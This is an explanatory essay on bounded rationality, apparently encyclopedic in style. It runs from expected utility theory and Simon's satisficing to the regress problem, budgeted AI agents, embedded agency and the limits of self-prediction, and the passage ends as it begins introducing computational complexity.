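# Bounded rationality: how humans, AI systems and other agents decide with simplified models of the world

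## The fully rational agent and what it would have to know

Bounded rationality is sensible choice by an agent with limited information, memory, time and computing power. An agent is anything that chooses actions based on information and goals, such as a person, an animal, a company, a state or an AI system. The American social scientist Herbert Simon coined the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s while criticising how economists then modelled choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the term now covers work in economics, psychology, biology, computer science and philosophy.

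This work mainly shares a point of departure, the "economic man" of traditional economic theory. This agent has complete information about the options, foresees what each would lead to, and can carry out whatever calculation identifies the best one. Later versions of the theory let the agent be uncertain about the world, but only in a very orderly way. It is hard to say what a bounded agent lacks without first saying what the unbounded one has, and a small example from a kitchen can introduce nearly all of it.

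### Savage's omelette

The example comes from *The Foundations of Statistics*, by the statistician Leonard Savage (1972), first published in 1954. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1977), in *Savage's Omelet*, described it as the book that "made Bayesian decision theory respectable". Bayesian theory treats probabilities as degrees of confidence and revises them as evidence comes in.

A cook making an omelette has broken five good eggs into a bowl. A sixth egg, which may be rotten, will go to waste if it isn't used in this omelette. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away unopened. These are the available actions, or acts. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant to the decision, and the state space is the list of all such descriptions. In this example there are two states, one in which the sixth egg is good and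 one in which it is rotten. An outcome, which Savage called a consequence, is anything that may happen to the person who acts as a result. Savage defined an act as a rule that assigns one consequence to each state, so two acts with the same consequences in every state count as the same act in his theory.

Savage filled in the table with words only, so the numbers below are illustrative. The cook gives the egg a 95% chance of being good, and the number after each outcome is its utility, a measure of how much the cook wants it.

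| Act | Egg good (0.95) | Egg rotten (0.05) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | Six-egg omelette: 10 | No omelette, five good eggs destroyed: 0 | 9.50 |
| Break into saucer | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash: 9 | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash: 7 | 8.90 |
| Throw away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed: 7 | Five-egg omelette: 8 | 7.05 |

The last column holds the expected utility of each act: the utility of each possible outcome, multiplied by its probability, and summed. In the notation of Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, where A is an act, S₁ to Sₘ are the states and Oⱼ is the outcome of A in state Sⱼ,

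EU(A) = p(S₁)·u(O₁) + … + p(Sₘ)·u(Oₘ).

For the saucer this gives 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 7 = 8.90. The rule is to choose an act with the highest total, so this cook should break the egg straight into the bowl, even though that act can lead to the worst outcome in the table.

The best choice depends on both the probabilities and the utilities. If p is the chance that the egg is good, the bowl is better than the saucer when 10p is more than 9p + 7(1 − p), that is, when p is above 7/8. A less confident cook should use the saucer, or throw the egg away if they think it more than two-thirds likely to be rotten. If the cook minded losing five good eggs much more, giving that outcome a utility of −20 instead of 0, the bowl's expected utility at the original odds would fall to 8.50 and the saucer would be better. Expected utility theory does not determine which utilities a cook ought to have.

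The cook's internal model consists of the states, their probabilities and the outcomes of each act. The cook uses it to predict what will happen, including what would happen under acts the cook doesn't take. The utilities are not part of the model, because they describe what the cook wants rather than what the cook expects.

The usual argument for multiplying and adding, rather than, say, picking the act with the least bad worst case, starts from preferences. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences among gambles fit the formula if they meet four conditions. The agent must be able to compare any two gambles, and its preferences must not run in a circle. If it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble that yields either A or C must be exactly as good to it as B. And if it prefers A to B, mixing each with the same third prospect,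 at the same odds, must not reverse that preference. Savage extended the result to cases such as horse races, where nobody supplies the probabilities. In these cases the agent's degrees of confidence also follow from its preferences.

The theorem is about consistency. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky (1988) write in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making* that an agent that compares actions consistently must behave as if it had probabilities and utilities and had calculated expected utility, even if it did no such calculation. Savage did not think the theorem's conditions could compel assent. To someone who knowingly preferred to break them, he could only describe his own reaction. When he noticed that his preferences were circular, he felt much the same discomfort as when he noticed a contradiction in his beliefs, and he found it easy to reverse one of the preferences.

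### Learning from evidence

Suppose the cook now puts the egg in a bowl of water and it floats. Say that 80% of rotten eggs float and 10% of good ones do. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the egg is rotten:

P(rotten | floats) = P(floats | rotten) × P(rotten) / P(floats) = (0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.040 / 0.135 ≈ 0.30.

Of 1,000 such eggs, 50 are rotten and 40 of those float, while 950 are good and 95 of those float. So 40 of the 135 floating eggs are rotten. Most floating eggs are still good because good eggs are so much more common, but seeing an egg float raises the probability that it is rotten from 5% to about 30%, which changes the decision. Breaking the egg into the saucer now has the highest expected utility, at 8.41, followed by throwing it away at 7.30. Breaking it into the bowl, which was the best act before the test, is now the worst at 7.04.

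The ideal agent learns only in this way. Binmore (2017) notes in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that counting cases justifies the rule only where the probabilities are long-run frequencies. Savage had to justify it separately for personal degrees of confidence, arguing from the consistency of an agent's preferences before and after it receives new information. In both cases, the rule can only redistribute probability among states already on the list.

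### What the agent would have to know

Savage's omelette problem is easy because he kept it small, and he restricted the whole theory to what he called small worlds. The same scheme requires a lot of the agent when it is used as a general account of choice.

The agent first needs to know every option, including every plan. Savage treated what looks like a chain of decisions as one decision, made at the start. "Break the egg into the bowl, and have toast if that goes wrong" is one act, and "break it into the bowl, and go out for breakfast if that goes wrong" is another. With three things to do with the egg and two possible results of the water test, there are 3² = 9 plans for what to do after the test. Five yes-or-no tests have 32 possible patterns of results, which gives 3³² plans, or nearly two quadrillion. An agent applying the scheme to its whole life would make a single choice now among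 all its possible policies.

The agent also needs a complete list of the possible states of the world, covering every doubt that bears on the choice, including doubt about how the world works. For instance, a cook may not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette. Savage's reply was that there are then four states instead of two, one for each combination of whether the egg is rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelette. Any other doubt can be handled the same way, but each one makes the list longer. The descriptions of outcomes get longer too. Thoma reports a rule from the philosopher James Joyce that a description of an outcome is incomplete if adding the presence or absence of some circumstance would make the agent like the outcome more or less. By this rule, "no omelette" is an incomplete description for a cook who cares whether there is bread in the house.

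Each state must then have an exact probability. Savage conceded that his postulates imply he could determine, to any degree of accuracy, his own probability that the next American president would be a Democrat, when in fact he could do so only roughly.

The agent needs a probability for every possible state of the world, and the number of states doubles with each additional yes-or-no fact. A dozen eggs, each good or rotten, have 2¹² = 4,096 possible states, and n such facts have 2ⁿ. A full joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination, takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, because the probabilities must sum to 1 and the last one follows from the rest. Five facts need 31 numbers, ten need 1,023, and thirty need 1,073,741,823. The agent must also know what each act would lead to in each state, so with thirty facts and three acts it needs a table of over three billion entries.

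A standard way to shorten the list of probabilities is to find facts that are independent of one another. In *Bayesian Networks without Tears*, the computer scientist Eugene Charniak (1991) works through an example with five facts: whether the family is out, whether the outdoor light is on, whether the dog has bowel trouble, whether the dog is in the yard, and whether its owner hears barking. Once the owner knows where the dog is, learning whether the family is out does not change the probability of hearing barking. A few independence assumptions of this sort reduce the 31 probabilities to 10, and for a network of ten facts they reduce 1,023 to 21.

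The saving is enormous, but the resulting probabilities are only as accurate as the independence assumptions behind them. The textbook chapter *The Bayesian Network Representation* gives an example from early medical diagnosis programs, which treated a patient's symptoms as independent of one another once the disease was known. High blood pressure and obesity both point to heart disease, but they tend to occur together, so such a program counted much the same evidence twice. Some studies found that diagnoses got worse as the programs took in more features. The ideal agent avoids this mistake by using independence only where it holds and the full distribution everywhere else.

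Finally, this account assumes that calculation takes no time or effort. The table leaves out the time the cook spends filling it in and the chance that the pan burns meanwhile.

### Logical omniscience

An ideal agent with unlimited computation must also know every fact that can be settled without observation, such as the digits of pi. Suppose a ticket pays $10 if some remote digit of pi is a 7. A sensible person who has not calculated the digit would probably treat the ten possibilities as equally likely and pay up to about $1. The ideal agent cannot do this. The digits follow from the definition of pi, so they are the same in every state of the world. "The digit is a 7" is therefore true in all states or in none, and its probability is 1 or 0. The agent must already know whether the ticket is worth $10 or nothing.

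Philosophers call this property logical omniscience, which means knowing everything that follows logically from what one already accepts. Savage wrote that an agent who believed the axioms of mathematics and everything they imply would have no use for studying mathematics and could give the ten-thousandth digit of pi on demand. In a 1967 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he added that someone who has to bet on a remote digit must compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computing costs more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for "the cost of thinking", and suspected, but could not prove, that the attempt would end in paradox.

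Several repairs exist. The statistician I. J. Good imagined an accomplice who knows the digit and reveals only part of what he knows, so that the bettor can be consistently uncertain about the accomplice. This preserves the formalism, but the uncertainty is now about the accomplice rather than the digit. Another group of statisticians kept omniscience as the standard and devised a measure of how far an agent's probabilities fall short of consistency. A third proposal is to count a possibility as open until the agent finds it inconsistent with what the agent knows, which seems closer to what people do. All ten digits are then open until somebody does the calculation. But this makes what counts as possible depend on how much checking the agent has done, and the ideal was meant to exclude facts of that kind.

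### Three questions about choice

Whether any of this is an objection depends on what the theory is for. Bell and colleagues separate three uses. A descriptive theory describes how people actually choose, and succeeds if it matches their choices. A normative theory describes how an ideally rational agent would choose, and succeeds if that ideal still seems right on reflection. A prescriptive theory recommends ways to help real people choose better, and succeeds if they do.

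One of their examples involves descriptive, normative and prescriptive questions. Researchers asked patients, graduate students and physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between two treatments. Nobody dies during treatment B, but fewer patients are alive five years later than with treatment A. When the researchers presented the figures as numbers dying, 61% preferred B, compared with 37% when they presented the same figures as numbers surviving. The descriptive task is to explain this gap. Normatively, there should be no gap, since the information is identical. The prescriptive task is to decide how a doctor should present the figures to the next patient. The researchers found that when people saw the figures both ways, they chose much as they did when they saw only the deaths.

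Expected utility theory can therefore fail in one role without failing in another. People do not compute remote digits of pi, which counts against the theory as a description of them but much less clearly counts against it as a standard. Thoma points out that the theory could even be the right standard for judging a choice but poor advice for making one, if most agents are bad at working out expected utilities and would do better with a simpler method.

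## What "bounded rationality" means

If most agents are bad at working out expected utilities, they need another way to decide. Simon developed one in four works over ten years.

In *Administrative Behavior*, a 1947 book about decisions in organisations, Herbert Simon listed three ways people fall short of the ideal agent. They know only part of what each option would lead to. They have to guess how much they will value outcomes they haven't yet experienced. And they think of only a few of the things they could do.

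Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) proposed building these limits into the theory of rational choice. The theory should take as given both an animal's top speed, which limits where it can go, and its computing capacity, which limits the choices it can work out. Simon tried this approach on two chess positions. Eight more moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences, but he needed to examine fewer than 100 because he was looking for a clearly winning line rather than the best one.

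In 1956 Simon named this way of choosing "satisficing", from "satisfy" and "suffice". He wrote that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice, but generally do not optimise. According to Competition Policy International, an antitrust journal that reprinted the 1955 paper, the phrase "bounded rationality" first appeared in 1957, when Simon collected his papers in *Models of Man*. There he stated the principle behind it: the mind's capacity for solving complex problems is very small compared with the size of the problems it would have to solve to be objectively rational, or even roughly so. Because the limit is relative to the size of the problem, a large company or a fast computer can be boundedly rational too.

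### Satisficing step by step

An agent satisfices when it searches until an option meets a set standard, and then takes that option. Simon called the standard an aspiration level. The procedure has four steps:

1. Decide what would be good enough.
2. Look at options one at a time, in whatever order they turn up.
3. Take the first option that meets the standard, and stop looking.
4. If good enough options are hard to find, lower the standard or look for other kinds of option. If they are easy to find, raise the standard.

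Simon's example is someone selling a house who considers $15,000 an acceptable price. By this standard, offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are both acceptable, although $25,000 is better. Simon defended this simplification on the grounds that the seller often does not have both offers at once, and must accept or refuse each one before the next arrives.

The fourth step makes the search likely to end. When a search goes badly, some agents carry out this step mostly by lowering their standard, and others mostly by looking for new options. Simon called the second group more persistent.

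Satisficing also works for an agent with several goals and no way to trade them off. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige can set a minimum for each, without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth. But separate minimums can exclude good options. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) gives the example of a traveller who wants a hotel room under $150, within five miles of a conference, with at least three stars and breakfast included. The traveller rejects an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and may end up in a barely acceptable room for just under $150. On reflection, the traveller would probably have preferred the first room.

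Some sellers set prices roughly as Simon described. Florian Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer analysed the pricing of 628 used-car dealers and found that 97% used a form of satisficing. Most started in the middle of the price range for comparable cars and cut the price by about 3% if the car had not sold after 24 days. A minority of 19%, mostly smaller dealers, set a low price and did not change it.

### Rational results and rational procedures

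The traveller in the hotel example chose a poor room, but the way of choosing it may have been sensible. Simon introduced two terms for this distinction in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976). Behaviour is substantively rational if it is appropriate to the agent's goals, given the conditions the agent faces, and procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation.

Simon illustrated substantive rationality with the problem of finding the cheapest diet that meets set nutritional requirements. Given the prices and contents of the available foods, the goal determines the answer, regardless of who is choosing or how. A study of procedural rationality would look at how someone finds such a diet and how much effort it takes.

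The two differ when nobody can find the best answer in the time available. Simon's example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 20 cities there are about 61 quadrillion possible trips. Simon concluded that a theory of rationality for such problems has to be about efficient ways of finding good solutions. Mathematicians have since found the shortest trips through tens of thousands of cities, using methods that rule out most trips without examining them. These better procedures let agents optimise in more cases, but there is still a limit to what they can optimise.

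A sensible procedure can also lead to a worse result on an easy problem. Simon described experiments in which people predict the next symbol in a random sequence that is 70% X and 30% O. Always predicting X would be right 70% of the time. Most people look for a pattern, and so predict X about 70% of the time, which makes them right in only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases. Looking for patterns is a reasonable habit, since many sequences outside laboratories have them, but here it lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points.

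Simon saw two ways to handle a problem that is too large to solve. One is to simplify the model until the agent can calculate the best option in it. He and his colleagues did this for factory production schedules by assuming that costs followed a simple quadratic formula. They thought real costs were close enough to quadratic that the best decision in the model would be a good one in the factory. The other way is to keep more detail in the model and accept a satisfactory option. Simon counted both as satisficing.

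### Four readings of the idea

Later researchers took Simon's idea in different directions, and they would differ in how they judge a house seller who accepts the first offer over $15,000.

One group of theories keeps optimisation but includes the costs of deciding. In the economist George Stigler's 1961 theory of information, a buyer keeps collecting prices until the expected saving from one more no longer covers the cost of getting it. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply similar reasoning to thinking. Their theory, resource rationality, ranks mental strategies by the expected utility of the resulting choices minus the cost of the time and effort they take. On this reading, the seller was rational if waiting for another offer would have cost more than it was likely to bring in.

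The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed bounded optimality in the 1990s. A program is bounded optimal for a particular machine if no other program the machine can run would have higher expected utility across the range of situations it will face. To be bounded optimal, the seller's rule would have to be the best one that the seller's brain could run, judged over many sales. The seller doesn't need to know that it is the best, or to have weighed any costs.

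The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky treated the mind's limits mainly as a source of error. They compared people's judgments and choices with those of the ideal agent and looked for systematic differences. Kahneman described the result as a map of bounded rationality. Kahneman and Tversky would ask how far the seller's price was from the price that maximizes expected utility, and whether other sellers make the same mistake.

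Gigerenzer, the psychologist who co-wrote the study of car dealers, judges a rule by how well it fits the environment in which people use it, which he calls ecological rationality. The idea builds on Simon's comparison of rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, whose blades are the agent's abilities and the structure of the task. The seller's rule may do well in a town with steady demand and badly in a boom. In some environments, simple rules can predict better than complicated ones.

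Kahneman and Tversky need the ideal agent's answer as a benchmark, so their approach works best on problems where someone can calculate that answer. Under the other three approaches, at least some shortcuts are rational. They differ in whether the agent, a designer or the environment determines which shortcut is right.

### Can optimisation replace satisficing?

Many economists would say that satisficing is just optimisation with all the costs included. Simon accepted this as a formal description, but thought it left out the practical problem of finding a procedure that the agent can carry out.

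Suppose a searcher receives offers one at a time. Each is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and each look costs 0.02. If the offer in hand is worth r, the chance that the next one is better is 1 − r, and the average improvement when it is better is (1 − r)/2. The expected gain from one more look is therefore (1 − r)²/2. Searching is worthwhile as long as this is more than 0.02, and the searcher should stop when

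(1 − r)²/2 = 0.02, so (1 − r)² = 0.04 and r = 0.8.

The best policy is to take the first offer of at least 0.8. One offer in five is that good, so the search takes five looks on average and costs 0.10. The average accepted offer is 0.90, which leaves 0.80 after costs.

An observer could not tell this searcher from a satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.8. But to calculate that number, the optimiser had to know:

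- the lowest and highest possible offers, and how likely each value in between was
- that the offers were independent of one another and would not get better or worse over time
- that new offers would keep coming for as long as the search went on
- the cost of each look, in the same units as the offers
- how to set up and solve the equation, which takes effort that the 0.02 does not include

In 1955, Simon had worked out a more general version of this problem for the house seller. On any given day, the best price to hold out for equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day's offers and continuing optimally. To calculate it, the seller needs "virtually complete information" about the chances of different offers in every later period. Simon thought a real seller would instead start with a high price, see what offers came in and adjust. His main argument against treating satisficing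 as optimisation was that agents generally don't know the costs of further search.

A satisficer doesn't need to get the standard exactly right. In the search problem, different fixed standards give these results:

| Standard | Average number of looks | Average accepted offer | Result after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.60 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.70 | 3.3 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
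| 0.80 | 5.0 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 10.0 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 20.0 | 0.98 | 0.58 |

Any standard between 0.6 and 0.9 gives at least 94% of the best possible result.

A mistake about the range of offers can do much more damage. Suppose the offers actually lie between 0 and 0.7. An optimiser who is certain that they go up to 1 will hold out for 0.8 forever, losing 0.02 with each refusal. A satisficer who starts at 0.8 and lowers the standard by 0.05 after each refusal gets about 0.44 on average, while a searcher who knew the true range would get 0.53. If the offers do go up to 1, the same satisficer gets about 0.77, slightly less than the optimiser's 0.80.

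A better optimiser would have been unsure about the range and would have learned from the low offers, but it would need a probability for every possible range and would have a much harder calculation to do. The satisficer has a weakness too. It has no rule for how fast to lower the standard, and a seller who lowers it too quickly will sell too cheaply.

### The regress objection

The cost of the calculation itself leads to a more general objection to optimising with all costs included. Savage's worry about the cost of thinking went back to 1954, when he suspected that treating calculation as an act to be decided on would lead to "fruitless and endless regression". The argument runs as follows:

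1. Finding the best act takes effort, so a rational agent should use the method of deciding that best balances the quality of its choices against the effort.
2. Finding that method is also a decision problem, and often a harder one than the original.
3. Solving it takes effort too, which the balance in step 1 left out.
4. Including this effort creates a new problem, to which steps 2 and 3 apply again, and so on without end.
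5. An agent with limited time cannot solve an endless series of problems.

At some point the agent has to use a method it has not shown to be the best. Thorstad illustrates the steps with saving for retirement. A person can pick an amount to save, or first choose a way to work out the amount, or first choose a way to choose among those ways.

In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, the economist Lipman (1991) tried to show that the series has an end. In one of his examples, an agent can take $100 or a gamble that pays $200 if a particular 500-digit number isn't prime and nothing if it is. Lipman treats both answers as possible as far as the agent knows, as with the remote digit of pi. The agent could try to compute the answer, but it may not know whether its calculator can handle the number. It could buy a book of algorithms, but it may not know whether the book would help.

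Lipman adds every way of reducing uncertainty to the agent's list of options, then accounts for the agent's uncertainty about those new options, and repeats. He proved that this eventually produces a list that another round wouldn't change, although it can take infinitely many rounds. The theorist goes through the rounds, and the agent only has to take the option on the final list that seems best to it.

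This shows that a theory of optimal deciding can be consistent, contrary to the strongest conclusion people draw from the regress. It is less helpful as an account of bounded agents because, as Thorstad points out, the problems look less like the ones such agents face as the theorist adds levels. Lipman also requires only that the agent pick the option it perceives as best, which is a much weaker standard than expected utility theory started with, so the agent may be badly wrong about its options.

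Another reply is to stop the regress early. Economists who model the time and effort that thinking takes usually count what goes into solving the original problem and ignore what goes into deciding how much to think about it. This is reasonable in a model, since further levels probably add little, but it doesn't explain why it is rational for the agent to stop there. Lin's *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* tries to answer that question.

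The most promising reply is that the agent does not have to choose its procedure. Evolution can favour animals that leave a poor feeding site at about the right time, even though no animal calculates that time. A person can learn from many small purchases how long to shop around, and training can adjust an AI system's procedures before anyone uses it. In each case, something other than the agent's deliberation selects the procedure, so the regress never starts. Simon's adjustable aspiration level works similarly, because the agent changes its standard by habit rather than by solving a further problem.

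Evolution, training and learning can give an agent a good procedure, but they don't guarantee one. Evolution and training fit procedures to past conditions, and conditions may have changed since. Learning works best when a problem comes up often and the results are quick and clear. Someone planning for retirement does it once and finds out decades later how well the plan worked. Bounded optimality has a related difficulty, because the designer looking for the best program also has limited time.

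Many followers of Simon call an act rational whenever a rational procedure produced it. Thorstad objects that the act and the deliberation behind it should be assessed separately. This seems right for the hotel example, where satisficing was a sensible way to choose but still led to the wrong room.

### AI agents with budgets

In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) applies Simon's idea to AI agents, meaning systems that pursue goals over time and work out their own courses of action. Such an agent has to decide what to do, but also how much computation, information, money and human attention to use in deciding, and how much risk to accept. Asking a supervisor for help, for example, uses some of the supervisor's limited attention.

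Foster distinguishes budgets from the limits operating systems place on ordinary programs. A program that exceeds its memory limit stops, whatever it was doing. An agent with a budget should spend more on a valuable goal than on a minor one, and should switch to a simpler approach as the money or time runs out. In his example, an agent monitoring a company's cloud computing notices a fault and starts renting extra machines to deal with it. The owner may discover the cost only after the agent has gone over budget, so Foster wants systems that predict spending and step in beforehand.

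He also suggests judging an agent's decision by the information, time and resources it had when it decided, which is close to Simon's procedural rationality. He argues for this conceptually and does not test whether agents built this way choose better. The regress also arises in practice here, because an agent uses up some of its limited computation when it reasons about how to allocate it.

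## Why an agent's model must be smaller than the world

With more memory and computation, an agent can keep a more detailed model and think about it for longer. But no amount of either would let it hold a complete model of the world and use it perfectly. The agent is part of the world it is modelling, and its predictions can change the outcomes it is trying to predict. Even a correct model may also take too long to use.

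### An agent inside the world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two agents. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He doesn't have to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same materials, and her decisions are among the facts about it. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Emmy embedded.

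The ideal agent of decision theory resembles Alexei, and so does AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised as a mathematical model of a perfect learner. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate and gives each one a weight, which halves for each extra bit in the program that describes the environment. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward. Under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in all of these environments. But no computer can run AIXI, so it could not exist inside any of them.

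The argument from size runs as follows:

1. An agent is a physical part of the world, and the world contains other things too.
2. A complete model needs a different internal state for each state the world could be in.
3. The whole world can be in more states than a finite part of it can.
4. So no finite agent has a complete model of the world.

Suppose an agent's memory holds 10 bits and the rest of the world holds 20. The whole world, including the memory, then has 2³⁰ possible states and the memory has 2¹⁰, so each memory state has to represent about a million world states on average. Adding 10 new bits to the memory doesn't reduce that number, because the world also grows by 10 bits. The agent can reduce it by turning part of the rest of the world into memory, but each world state gets its own memory state only when the memory is the whole world.

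The second premise is the most doubtful. One of the two main objections to it is that a program can contain a full description of itself. A quine, for example, is a program that prints its own code. It stores a text and uses it twice, once as instructions and once as words to print, so it doesn't need endless copies within copies. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent program and a universe program that refer to each other's code in this way. Self-reference alone therefore doesn't rule out a complete model. But a quine describes only its fixed code, and the counting argument is about the changing contents of memory. Even an agent that has its own code may have to run it to find out what it will do, which takes as long as doing it.

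The other objection is that the world may be large but simple. An agent that knew a few short laws and the starting conditions could work out everything else when it needed to. A good test is Conway's Game of Life, which Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) use in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. Life takes place on an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead. Its only laws are that, at each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are.

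To predict one cell in Conway's Game of Life one step ahead, an agent has to know 9 cells, the cell itself and its 8 neighbours. Two steps ahead takes 25 cells, and k steps ahead takes (2k + 1)², which is 441 cells for 10 steps and 40,401 for 100. The rule is short, but the agent needs more facts the further ahead it predicts. Patterns in Life can also perform any computation a computer can, so there is no general shortcut for finding out what a pattern will eventually do.

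Some patterns are easy to predict. An empty grid, for example, stays empty. An agent can store such regular parts of the world compactly, so the objection succeeds for those parts. The size argument rules out only a model that keeps every detail, whatever the details turn out to be. How much an agent loses by leaving out details depends on what it wants, and a cook making an omelette can ignore nearly all of them.

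### The big world hypothesis

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains agents through rewards, have made a related claim, which Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton called the big world hypothesis in 2024. The hypothesis is that the world is bigger than the agent, so the agent may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed way of behaving. It should instead keep adjusting an approximate solution as its experience changes. For example, a delivery robot with too little memory for a map of the whole city could map the district it is in and overwrite that map when it moves to another.

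Earlier researchers formalised the idea by capping the agent's memory, computing power or energy. Lewandowski and colleagues object that such caps can be arbitrary and can limit the benefit of making agents larger, so they build the limit into the setting instead. Their environment can carry out any computation, and each part of it follows the same local rule, as in Conway's Game of Life. The agent is a pattern in a finite region of it. The agent takes in signals from its surroundings, updates its internal state and produces outputs, all through the environment's own rule. For the agent, this is a standard reinforcement learning problem in which it sees only part of the world's state, except that the world has infinitely many states.

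The size of the agent's internal state space provably limits its capacity. Since that size is finite, an agent of any capacity has some sequences of inputs and outputs that it cannot produce. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, an engineer can in principle enlarge an agent until its capacity exceeds its environment's.

This proof depends mostly on its setting, because a finite agent in an unbounded world must have some limit. The result doesn't show how much worse the agent does because of that limit. Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that an agent that stops learning does worse than it could, but only for a goal that they designed, called interactivity. An agent scores well on it when its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. In practice, they compare the agent's prediction errors with the errors it would make if it had stopped learning, so an agent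 that does stop scores zero. With other goals, an agent may lose nothing by stopping, such as a cook who only wants to make good omelettes and has already learned how.

### Predictions that defeat themselves

An agent without a complete model might still answer any question correctly by collecting the relevant facts each time somebody asks. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew all the forces in nature and the position of every particle, and could calculate the whole future from them. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) considers what would happen if such an intellect had to deal with a simple box.

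A box has a red light and a green light. If it is fed the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and if the prediction is red, it flashes green. Such a box is easy to build and needs no randomness. If Laplace's intellect has to feed its own prediction to the box, any prediction it makes will be wrong. More knowledge and computing power don't help, because the box acts only after it has received the prediction.

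In *Physical limits of inference*, David Wolpert (2007) proved that for every predicting device in the universe, there is a quantity with two possible values that the device cannot infer. He describes a device by its setup, which includes the question it is asked, and by its eventual yes-or-no answer. Both are facts about the universe because the device is part of it. The device can infer a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is this the value?"

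The proof uses the device's own answer as the quantity. If the device is asked, "Will your answer to this question be no?", both yes and no are wrong answers. Yes is wrong because the device didn't answer no, and no is wrong because it did.

The question doesn't have to mention the device. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives a version about the state of the universe at noon. Suppose a list contains the noon state from every possible history in which the device is answering "yes" at 11 a.m. At 10 a.m., someone asks the device whether the universe's noon state will be missing from the list. If the device answers "yes", the noon state will be on the list, so the answer is wrong. If it answers "no", the noon state will be missing from the list, so that answer is wrong too, as long as the laws of physics never lead two different histories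 to the same state.

The theorem holds even in a finite, deterministic universe with no chaos, and even for devices that can compute things no ordinary computer can. It also holds if the device's program already contains the correct answer. Adding a second device to handle the questions the first gets wrong doesn't help, because the two together form a larger device, and there is some question that it can't answer correctly either. Wolpert also showed that two devices cannot both reliably predict each other if each can be set up independently of the other.

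Wolpert points out that these limits often don't matter, because people usually want answers to particular questions, and he proved that for any single quantity, some device can infer it. A bystander who knows what prediction the box will receive, and keeps quiet, can predict the box correctly every time. The theorem applies to devices of any size, from a pocket calculator to a computer as large as a planet.

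The box doesn't show that the world is random, either. Ismael argues that a predictor inside a deterministic world can never be sure it has collected everything that matters, because any set of past events is compatible with some further influence arriving from elsewhere. This is especially clear in relativity, where tomorrow's events here depend partly on events so far away that no signal from them has reached us yet.

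How much these effects matter depends on how strongly predictions influence what they are about. Tide forecasts have almost no effect on the tides, but Ismael notes that published election forecasts influence who votes. The influence can also make a prediction true. If the question is "Will your answer be yes?", either answer would be correct, so the predictor can choose one. People are often in this position when they predict their own next act. Someone who says "I'll have tea", and then has tea because they said so, didn't need to work out from other facts what they would have.

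An agent that tries to deduce its own action can end up making the worse choice. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that can read its own code and is designed to get as much money as possible. It can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that doing so leads to more money, and otherwise takes the $10. Consider the sentence "If I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0." If the program found a proof of this sentence, it would take the $5. The second half would then be true, because in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. So the program can prove that if the sentence has a proof, the sentence is true. By Löb's theorem, the sentence therefore has a proof. Given enough time, the program finds it and takes the $5.

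Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that this outcome depends on making the $10 the default. Still, the program goes wrong by reasoning correctly about itself, so more self-knowledge doesn't always lead to better choices.

### When a correct model takes too long to use

Even if an agent's model is correct and its predictions don't affect anything, the agent still has to find the best act. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates the difficulty with a salad bar. If each ingredient adds a fixed amount of taste, a diner can consider the ingredients one at a time. But some ingredients taste good separately and awful together, so to be sure of the best salad the diner has to consider combinations. Thirty ingredients make over a billion possible salads, and checking one per second would take about 34 years.

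Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, which would mean that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

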